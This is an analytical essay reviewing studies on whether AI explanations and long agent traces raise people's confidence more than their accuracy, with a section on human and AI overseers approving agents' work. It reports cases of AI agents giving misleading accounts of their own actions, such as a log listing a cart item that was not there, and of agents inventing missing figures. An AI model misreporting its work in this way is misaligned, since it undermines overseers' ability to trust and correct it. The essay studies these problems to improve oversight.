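Taken together, studies of clinicians give slightly more favourable results than Oskamp's. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, in which 1,485 clinicians made judgements such as diagnoses or predictions of violence. Confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.15 (interval 0.06 to 0.24). More confident clinicians are therefore a little more likely to be right, but confidence accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because Miller and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured small studies with low or negative correlations.

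Miller and colleagues describe this as better calibration than people had assumed, but a correlation is closer to a measure of discrimination. Plous gives the example of someone who is right 50% of the time when 70% confident, 60% when 80% confident and 70% when 90% confident. This person's confidence correlates perfectly with their accuracy, yet they are always 20 points overconfident. If they read another file and added five points to every confidence rating without becoming more accurate, the correlation would still be perfect but they would be 25 points overconfident.

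A correlation between confidence and accuracy across judgements also reflects differences between patients and between clinicians. A psychologist may rightly feel surer about a patient with an obvious phobia than about one with vague complaints. That would raise the correlation, even if reading 50 more pages about the second patient made her more confident but no more accurate. To detect that effect, researchers have to compare her confidence and accuracy on the same patients before and after she reads more about them.

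In the meta-analysis, confidence followed accuracy least closely in studies where clinicians made repeated judgements. That would fit the suspicion that answering repeatedly raises confidence by itself, but those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

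## Do AI explanations raise confidence without raising accuracy?

AI systems often provide an explanation with their answer, such as a paragraph of reasoning or a picture that highlights the parts of an image that affected the result. For someone who makes the final judgement, the explanation is extra information about the case, like another instalment of Oskamp's file. Several researchers have measured how explanations affect accuracy and confidence, with very different results.

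### Visual puzzles in three stages

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the older experiments. It gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. The students first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own, and after seeing an explanation they could change their answer again. At each stage they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and they earned money for every correct answer.

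| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students more confident but no more accurate, as the strong claim predicts. The AI's answer raised their accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points but barely changed their confidence. Over the whole sequence, the students became considerably more accurate but only slightly more confident. We can't tell from the ratings whether they ended up overconfident.

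Repetition is a less obvious explanation here than in Oskamp's experiment, since confidence did not rise when the students answered for the second time. But the AI had often contradicted them just before they gave that second answer. The puzzles came in two blocks, and each block ended early if the AI had disagreed with the student's first answer four times. This disagreement may have lowered the students' confidence and hidden a rise from repetition. If so, part of the later increase was only a recovery. A group that answered a third time without seeing an explanation would have shown whether repetition contributed to the increase.

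The finding that accuracy did not change is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many participants they needed, and they advise caution about the results that showed no difference. With only 27 students, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Some of the explanations supported wrong answers. In one block, the answers and explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. It had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles, and the researchers showed its explanations unedited. In the other block, the answers came from a network built for such puzzles, and the explanation was a coloured heat map. The researchers made the map by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how much the network's score for its chosen answer changed. Such a map correctly shows which areas affected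 the score, even when the answer is wrong. But a student who learns that the network responded to one corner of a panel still doesn't know whether it found the right rule.

A follow-up study divided 100 students into five groups of 20. The group that worked alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, with or without an explanation, heat map or list of probabilities. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so a student who always copied its answer would have scored 60%.

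### Why logic questions came out differently

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped students a great deal on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They divided 80 students into four groups of 20, and everyone answered ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. In the table, error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one.

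| What students saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations scored 24 points higher than those who saw only its answers, and above the model's own 60%. About 16 of the 24 points came from accepting more of its right answers and about 8 from correcting more of its mistakes. Explanations of wrong answers therefore seem to have helped some students notice the errors, although the group still missed more than half of them.

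The error recovery figures depend on only four questions. The 20 students who saw the AI's explanations had 80 chances to correct a mistake and took 38 of them, compared with 22 in the group without explanations. If the explanation of one wrong answer contained an obvious slip, that question alone could have produced the difference. The overall gain in accuracy is harder to dismiss, but it comes from only ten questions.

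These students rated how well they understood the AI, how clear its support was and how much they trusted it, but not their own confidence. Those who read the AI's explanations gave average ratings of 4.4 to 4.5 out of 5. The experiment shows that explanations can raise accuracy, so the strong claim doesn't hold for AI explanations in general. The weaker claim could still be true, because the students' confidence might have risen by more than 24 points.

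Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the text of the question, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. Checking may also be easier when the question states every premise. The visual explanations may have been worse, too. Claude had trouble counting shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to add the counts to its instructions.

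The two tasks used different models, different students and explanations of different quality, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered. Giving the same students equally good explanations on both tasks would be a fairer test of whether verbal problems have an advantage. The participants were university students in scientific and technical subjects, who may be better than most people at following a formal argument.

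### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier series of experiments on whether the length of an explanation affects confidence. The researchers recruited 301 people and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. The study was first released as a preprint and later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

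Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and gave the probability that each answer was right, so the study measured confidence in the AI's answers, not in the participants' own. In the main comparison, with 179 people, answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations typically had 115 words, the short ones 34, and the bare statements about nine. People were more confident with a short explanation than with a bare statement, and more confident still with a long one.

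Longer explanations could not have made the answers more accurate, because the researchers fixed each answer before generating any explanation of it. The extra words raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one the higher probability 57% of the time with the bare statements and 54% with the long explanations. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would favour the right one 50% of the time.

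Later experiments have not clearly repeated this effect of explanation length. In Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), *The Explanation Makes Sense*, 124 people each read three short news extracts and classified them as politically left, centre or right. They then saw a label from GPT-4o with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, and classified the extracts again. Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. It rose by 0.49 with the longer explanations and 0.38 with the shorter ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

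However, people who received the longer explanations changed 20% of their classifications, compared with 8% in the other group. The model's label differed between the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles, but the result held when the researchers excluded those articles.

The participants agreed with the reference labels 47% of the time both before and after they saw the AI's material. They switched to the reference label 19 times and away from it 19 times, so the changes balanced out, much as they had among Oskamp's judges.

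Agreement with a label is a less reliable measure of accuracy than the result of a horse race. Each article's reference label came from AllSides, which rates the political leaning of publishers, and a left-leaning publisher can print a neutral article. Two trained researchers independently classified the extracts and matched the labels 90% and 82% of the time. The labels are therefore informative, but some of the participants' "wrong" answers were probably defensible.

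Wang and colleagues also showed the label and the explanation together, and nobody classified the extracts a second time without them, so the rise in confidence could have come from the label, the explanation or another look at the article.

### When people can read the evidence themselves

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding an explanation to an AI system's answer and found no effect on confidence. The study asked 208 people to consider eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the system's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open two documents containing evidence. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, participants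 chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Explanations made no detectable difference to confidence, to trust in the system or to how often people used its verdicts. The system was right about four claims and wrong about four. If we count using a right verdict or researching a wrong one as a good decision, all three groups made good decisions between 68% and 70% of the time. The study therefore found no evidence that explanations raise confidence or improve decisions. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this paper as a chapter, so the two are not independent results.

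The evidence documents probably explain much of the difference from the visual puzzles. Of the people without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Many people seem to have read the explanation instead of a document. The three groups may therefore have ended up with similar amounts of information, in which case the experiment mainly tested how people were informed rather than how much information they had. The students solving puzzles had nothing else to read, so an explanation could only add to their information.

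Warren and colleagues had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but could have missed a small one. They also changed the task after people in earlier trials concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI. The final version added a five-minute limit per claim and asked people whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. With more time or a different question, explanations might have mattered even less.

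### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The probabilities that a language model assigns to its answers can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when a random right answer was compared with a random wrong one, the model had given the right one a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time. The explanations evidently didn't convey the useful information in the probabilities.

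The researchers therefore had the models write explanations with three levels of certainty, using opening phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. To estimate the effect of always matching the wording to the probability the model gave its answer, the researchers analyzed only the responses in which the two matched. In these responses, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

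Nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take phrases like "somewhat sure" more seriously, or they might stop noticing them after seeing them many times.

Matching the wording also did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants judged the model's answer and then chose their own, agreeing with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but knew too little to replace it with a better one. The improvement in their confidence judgements is still useful if they can pass doubtful cases to someone who knows more.

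Later attempts to communicate uncertainty have done less well. In the fact-checking experiment, people who read about the sources of the system's uncertainty made no better decisions than other participants, and some found the explanations contradictory. One explanation of the windmill verdict cited parts of the same sentence as reasons to be both more and less certain.

The LSAT students who saw the AI's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers. Cohen and colleagues note that the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, so wording matched to those probabilities would also have expressed high confidence in wrong answers. Such wording can help only if the model's probabilities are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

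### True and false explanations

The information in Oskamp's pages and Slovic's variables was true, but AI explanations aren't always. When an AI's answer is wrong, its explanation usually contains a false statement or a faulty step, though it may instead consist of true facts that support the wrong answer.

Even a right answer can come with a false explanation. In one question that Steyvers and colleagues used, a cart runs into another and sticks to it, and the task is to identify what the two carts have in common just afterward. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. But one of its confident explanations included the false claim that velocity, rather than momentum, is conserved in collisions. One of its hesitant explanations included the suggestion that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together.

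An explanation can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer even if everything it says about the case is true. Sun distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from those that faithfully reflect the model's decision process, and warns that plausible but unfaithful ones can create unjustified confidence. A person deciding whether a claim is true may not need a faithful explanation if the evidence in it is good, but faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know whether the same model will handle the next case well.

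All of these experiments included some explanations that were not true. The experiments on visual puzzles, logic questions and factual claims, and the one by Steyvers and colleagues, included explanations for wrong answers. In the news experiment, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels only 49% of the time, though the researchers did not treat the mismatches as simple errors. Average results hide the differences between cases where the AI's answer was right and cases where it was wrong. The table also includes results from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an older experiment in which people checked difficult claims with the help of GPT-3.5.

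| Experiment | Comparison | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, in stages | AI's answer → answer and explanation | 64.8% → 62.0% | 33.7% → 33.7% |
| LSAT questions | AI's answer → answer and explanation | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| News extracts | No AI → label and explanation | 68% → 76% | 26% → 18% |
| Checking claims with GPT-3.5 | No AI → answer and explanation | 61% → 87% | 49% → 35% |

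The last two rows combine the effects of the answer and the explanation, so they can't show what the explanation did by itself. They do show why overall accuracy can rise, fall or stay level depending on the AI. Suppose the AI is right in a share h of cases, and its material raises people's accuracy by g points in those cases and lowers it by l points in the others. Their overall accuracy changes by

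hg − (1 − h)l

In the news experiment, g and l were both about 8 points and h was 49%, so the gains and losses cancelled out. If people had responded the same way to a model that matched 80% of the labels, their agreement would have risen by about five points. Agreement therefore stayed at 47% partly because of the model's quality and partly because of how people used the information. For GPT-3.5, g was 26 and l was 14, so gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right 35% of the time. The model was right about 78% of the claims, and people's overall accuracy rose from 59% to 74%.

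In the news experiment, confidence rose by 0.46 when the model's label matched the reference label and by 0.45 when it didn't. If the reference labels are correct, people gained about as much confidence from wrong labels as from right ones. This is a problem of discrimination, because accuracy changed differently in the two sets of cases while confidence rose about equally in both.

Si and colleagues also gave another group the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia, with no AI verdict or explanation. This group's accuracy was 73%, almost the same as with explanations. On the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, they scored 54%, compared with 49% for people who had no help and 35% for those who read its explanations, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. Each group had only 16 people, so the 54% is a rough figure, but it suggests that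 the AI's mistakes, rather than the extra reading, lowered people's accuracy on these claims.

False advice can raise confidence much more than Oskamp or Slovic saw. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In an experiment with 812 people, participants could decline to answer, and some could ask the AI for advice. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 when they could consult it. The share of correct answers fell from 28% without the AI to 10% with it.

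Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with access to the AI answered 17% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for those without it. The group with AI access was still about twice as confident.

Slovic's handicappers received accurate figures, whereas these participants trusted a source that the researchers had arranged to be wrong. Even an ideal reasoner can become more confident and less accurate when a usually reliable source gives a false report. The participants' mistake, if they made one, was to trust the AI too much on questions of this kind. Warning people that an AI system makes mistakes might help with false advice, but it wouldn't correct someone who overestimates the value of accurate details. That overestimation is the greater concern when people check AI agents by reading long,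 truthful records of their work.

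## Would overseers approve too readily after rich, accurate AI reports?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files or running code. It often asks an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, to approve the work after reading a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps and reasoning. If traces affect overseers the way the extra pages affected Oskamp's readers, overseers may approve flawed work because they have read so much about it.

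This worry rests on four premises:

- The agent's reports are true and long.
- Much of their content is redundant, or is not diagnostic of the flaw that matters.
- Overseers become more confident as they read more.
- Whether they approve depends on how confident they are.

If all four premises hold, longer reports should lead overseers to approve more often without making their approvals more reliable. The evidence for the premises is uneven, and the experiments closest to real oversight have given conflicting results. Even where all four hold, the extra confidence does harm only in some decisions.

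### When extra confidence changes a decision

Suppose approving sound work gains 1 unit, approving flawed work costs 9, and holding back gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that the work is sound, approval is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

The result is positive only when p is above 90%, so an overseer should approve only if she is more than 90% sure.

An overseer who reads a trace and concludes that the work is sound might be right in 70% of such cases. If she feels 75% sure, she is slightly overconfident but still withholds approval, whereas at 97% she approves and loses an average of 2.0 units per case. The table shows how the result changes with her accuracy and the loss from a mistake.

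| Cost of a wrong approval | Confidence needed to approve | Accuracy | Confidence | Decision | Average result per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 75% | Hold back | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 97% | Approve | −2.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 97% | Approve | +0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 97% | Approve | +0.4 |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 85% | Hold back | 0 |

Overconfidence leads to a bad approval only when the approval threshold lies between the overseer's accuracy and her confidence. An overseer who is 70% accurate but 97% confident is wrong to approve if a mistake loses 9 units and right to approve if it loses 1, though she is 27 points overconfident in both cases. An underconfident overseer makes the opposite mistake. If she holds back work that is 95% likely to be sound when a mistake would lose 9 units, she gives up an average of half a unit per case, and a longer report that made her more confident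 would help her.

Overseers can usually do more than approve or reject. Suppose this one can order a check that reveals any flaw, perhaps by asking a specialist to look, but lowers her payoff by half a unit. The check is better than immediate approval if 9(1 − p) is more than 0.5, or when p is below about 94%. At 75% confidence she orders the check and gains 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 units per case. At 97% she skips it and loses 2.0. If the check lowered her payoff by only a tenth of a unit, she would have to be 99% sure to skip it, so checks with small deductions protect people who are moderately overconfident.

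*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a similar choice for AI reviewers. Claude agents reviewed AI-written drafts containing figures from company accounts. They were told that looking up a figure would take 3 minutes and missing an error would lose 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the error rate was 2%, three in four reviewers checked nothing. Reviewers checked more when the stated rate was higher.

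Skipping the full check is sensible if the rate really is 2%. But if it were 10%, a reviewer who believed it was 2% would skip a 27-minute check that saves an hour on average. The experiment shows how a belief about reliability affects checking, but the researchers supplied that belief directly and the reviewers were not people. Among the students Hong and colleagues studied, the most overconfident group also asked for further symptoms least often.

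### How much of a report helps to find the flaw?

Much of a typical trace is of little use to an overseer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined the traces of web agents on 96 tasks. The agents took about 12 steps and visited about five pages per task. Two of the researchers marked every step that a reader would need to trace or verify the answer, and only 25% of steps qualified. The rest included loading homepages, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

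The useful quarter can still be decisive. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. An overseer who notices the location can reject the answer, even if the trace also records a lot of irrelevant scrolling. Some of the steps the researchers excluded might also reveal a flaw. If an agent fails to find a price but later gives one anyway, the failed search is a good reason to ask where the price came from.

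Reports are not always true, either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a user who believed a log listing three items in an online shopping cart when the browser showed only two. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour. False reports are a different problem from the one that affected Oskamp's judges. (A system could also mislead by reporting only favourable truths, which is a separate risk.)

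A true statement can be convincing even if it doesn't help show whether a conclusion is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Passing tests is evidence only about the requirements those tests cover.

### Do longer reports make people surer, and do surer people approve?

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700. An overseer makes the same kind of prediction when they approve one piece of work and then trust the agent with the next.

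In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations also raised people's confidence, and Cohen and colleagues found that explanations of visual puzzles raised confidence while accuracy stayed flat. But explanations made no difference to confidence in Sun's fact-checking experiment, where people could also open the evidence themselves. They were more confident when the AI system expressed high certainty. The amount of explanation may matter most when overseers have only the report to read.

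Confidence plausibly affects approval, but the link is loose. In *EduPanel* (2026), for example, experts' opinions of an AI system's work had little effect on their own decisions. The experts rated teaching videos and saw AI ratings, some with planted errors. They flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but rarely revised their own ratings.

Overseers also approve work for reasons other than confidence. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant noticed that an agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that one of six recipes was missing and thought five were probably enough. Shorter or better reports might not have changed either decision.

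### People reviewing a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web for its user and displays its steps, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem, which happened six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price when it couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

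The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who approved wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still fail at one step, and that failure is harder to see in a flowchart than the plan is. But each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may have caused some of the difference.

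For the third study, the researchers built an interface that kept the full trace and added a checklist, a list of assumptions, highlighting and links. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the plain trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Plain trace | New interface |
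|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when approving a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more errors. Their accuracy rose slightly, only because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

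The most worrying change is that, with the new interface, participants were about as confident when they approved a wrong answer as when they approved a right one. With the plain trace, they were 1.4 points more confident when the answer was right, so an organisation could have sent the hesitant approvals to someone else for a second look. With the new interface, hesitation would no longer have helped to locate the mistakes.

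These results are very uncertain. Participants made only 11 wrong approvals with each interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence in those cases runs from almost nothing to a very large effect. The interval for the overall rise in confidence includes zero. Participants reported their confidence on a rating scale, so we can't tell whether it crossed a threshold such as 90%.

The study also does not cleanly test accurate reports. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own reasoning, so it showed a green tick beside requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence. The interface changed both how participants found information and how much they had, so the extra material alone may not explain the result.

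With the new interface, participants approved 24 right answers and 11 wrong ones. If each right approval gained 1 unit and each wrong one lost 9, they would have lost 75 units overall, or 2.1 per approval. But the researchers had chosen a set of answers in which half were wrong. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people caught the same share of errors, about 95% of their approvals would be right, and approving would produce a net gain. Whether overseers approve too readily therefore depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how they read its reports.

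### Code that looked fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run their own tests, question the agent and make corrections before handing over the work.

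They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. After each task, they rated how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the final code met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

Confidence varied much less between tasks than success did:

| Task | Defects fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
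| Recording class attendance | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Finding each machine's latest status | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Calculating members' bills | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero. Entering a cancelled charge would have been a reasonable test too, but it would not have exposed the defect.

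In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But in 23 cases their checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. These checks could produce true, reassuring results that had nothing to do with the defect.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Stopping early may have caused some of the failures, but the time on successful tasks also includes correcting the defect.

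This study supports the premise that overseers can collect evidence that isn't diagnostic. It doesn't show that such evidence made the participants more confident, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the amount of information. The participants might have been just as confident after reading one line from the agent.

### When more information prevented bad approvals

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did vary the amount of information, and found that more information helped. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so an overseer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

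The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four groups, each with a different approval screen. The first screen showed a brief description of the action, and the second added the exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

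| Approval screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Accuracy | Brier score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 0.210 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 0.187 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 0.164 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts with combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 0.143 | 33 seconds |

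People who saw the instructions and full log approved far fewer unsafe actions than those who saw only a brief description, and they didn't do this by rejecting everything. The extra information was diagnostic, because nobody could recognise the invoice problem without knowing both the restriction and where the file came from. Slovic's handicappers, by contrast, already had the variables they considered most useful before they received more. Stating the consequence as well reduced unsafe approvals further, but this could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 fewer unsafe approvals per hundred to 4 more.

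Most of the fall in the Brier score reflects higher accuracy, although Hossain and colleagues interpret it as better calibration. The part of the score that depends only on accuracy, p(1 − p), falls from 0.217 with the brief description to 0.174 with the full log, which accounts for about 0.042 of the 0.046 improvement. The rest could come from better calibration or better discrimination.

These results contradict the strong claim, because accuracy rose by nine points between the brief description and the full log. They don't rule out the weaker claim, because we can't tell from the scores alone whether average confidence also rose, perhaps by more than nine points. Still, an organisation would probably accept overseers being somewhat more overconfident if they approved 33% of unsafe actions instead of 55%.

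### AI overseers that rejected good work

Some organisations use one AI model to check another's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed traces make such overseers too trusting, and found that the traces made some too suspicious instead.

Five AI models acted as overseers, judging restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. A user might ask for an inexpensive French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke one. When it broke one, the evidence always included a customer review that showed the violation. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and reviews the same while changing the trace. Each overseer judged each recommendation without a trace and with three different traces, which ranged from a four-step summary to a long account claiming that the assistant had rechecked the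 crucial requirement. The traces added claims about how carefully the assistant had worked but no new evidence, and some of those claims were false when the recommendation broke a requirement.

Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught almost every flawed recommendation, whether or not they saw a trace. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. The effect varied greatly between models. With the most elaborate trace, Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude models' rates rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

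Missing restaurant names explained part of the problem. In about 60% of the wrong rejections in this condition, the overseer mentioned being unable to tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names cut wrong rejections substantially, but in three of the five models the wrong rejection rate still rose with more elaborate traces. For Qwen3-Next, it rose from 25% to 65%. In many of the remaining cases, the overseer rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met a requirement.

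Qwen3-Next was also almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma, another of the susceptible models, was less confident when it wrongly rejected good work, at 76 compared with 91. A person supervising Gemma could use its low confidence as a warning, but this would hardly work with Qwen3-Next. These figures compare right decisions with wrong ones, so we can't tell from them whether longer traces made either model more confident.

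Excessive suspicion can be costly even when mistakes are expensive. Take 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, with a gain of 1 for a right approval and a cost of 9 for a wrong one. Using the average results for reviews without restaurant names:

- with no trace, the overseers approve 305 sound recommendations and 7 flawed ones, for a total of 305 − 63 = 242 units
- with a detailed trace, they approve 200 sound ones and no flawed ones, for a total of 200 units

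The detailed trace prevents seven bad approvals but also 105 good ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that its benefit would equal its harm only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting good work.

Several things might explain why these overseers became more suspicious while some of the people reviewing Magentic-UI became more trusting. The AI overseers were told to verify claims and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong, so they may have seen each additional claim as one more thing that needed proof. They also always had the decisive review in front of them. If the researchers had buried it in hundreds of pages, a confidently worded trace might have led the overseers to miss it.

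### How overseeing differs from forecasting

Overseers can often check an AI's work directly by running the code, opening the web page or recalculating the bill. A single well-chosen check can settle whether the work is sound. Slovic's handicappers could not look up the winner before making a prediction, and no additional statistic could settle who would win. More information therefore has more room to improve accuracy in oversight than it had in the classic experiments.

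Sometimes the report contains a decisive check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, describe proof assistants, programs that mechanically verify every step of a mathematical proof. If a proof assistant verifies an agent's proof, the overseer only has to make sure that the agent proved the theorem she wanted, rather than judge whether 500 pages of algebra look convincing. But such evidence is not yet routine. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

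Overseers must also recognise decisive evidence when they have it. In 35 cases, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants produced evidence that could expose the silent defect, but in five of these they failed to see what it meant.

Feedback could help overseers. Oskamp's readers never learned which of their answers were right, but Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing them and 18 of 35 afterwards, while their average confidence fell slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Accuracy rose without a rise in confidence, the reverse of Oskamp's result. Practice may have contributed, since no group continued without seeing results. Feedback is also less complete in ordinary work, where an overseer will count a flawed approval as a success if nobody discovers the flaw.

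A visible mistake may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the drop needs confirmation.

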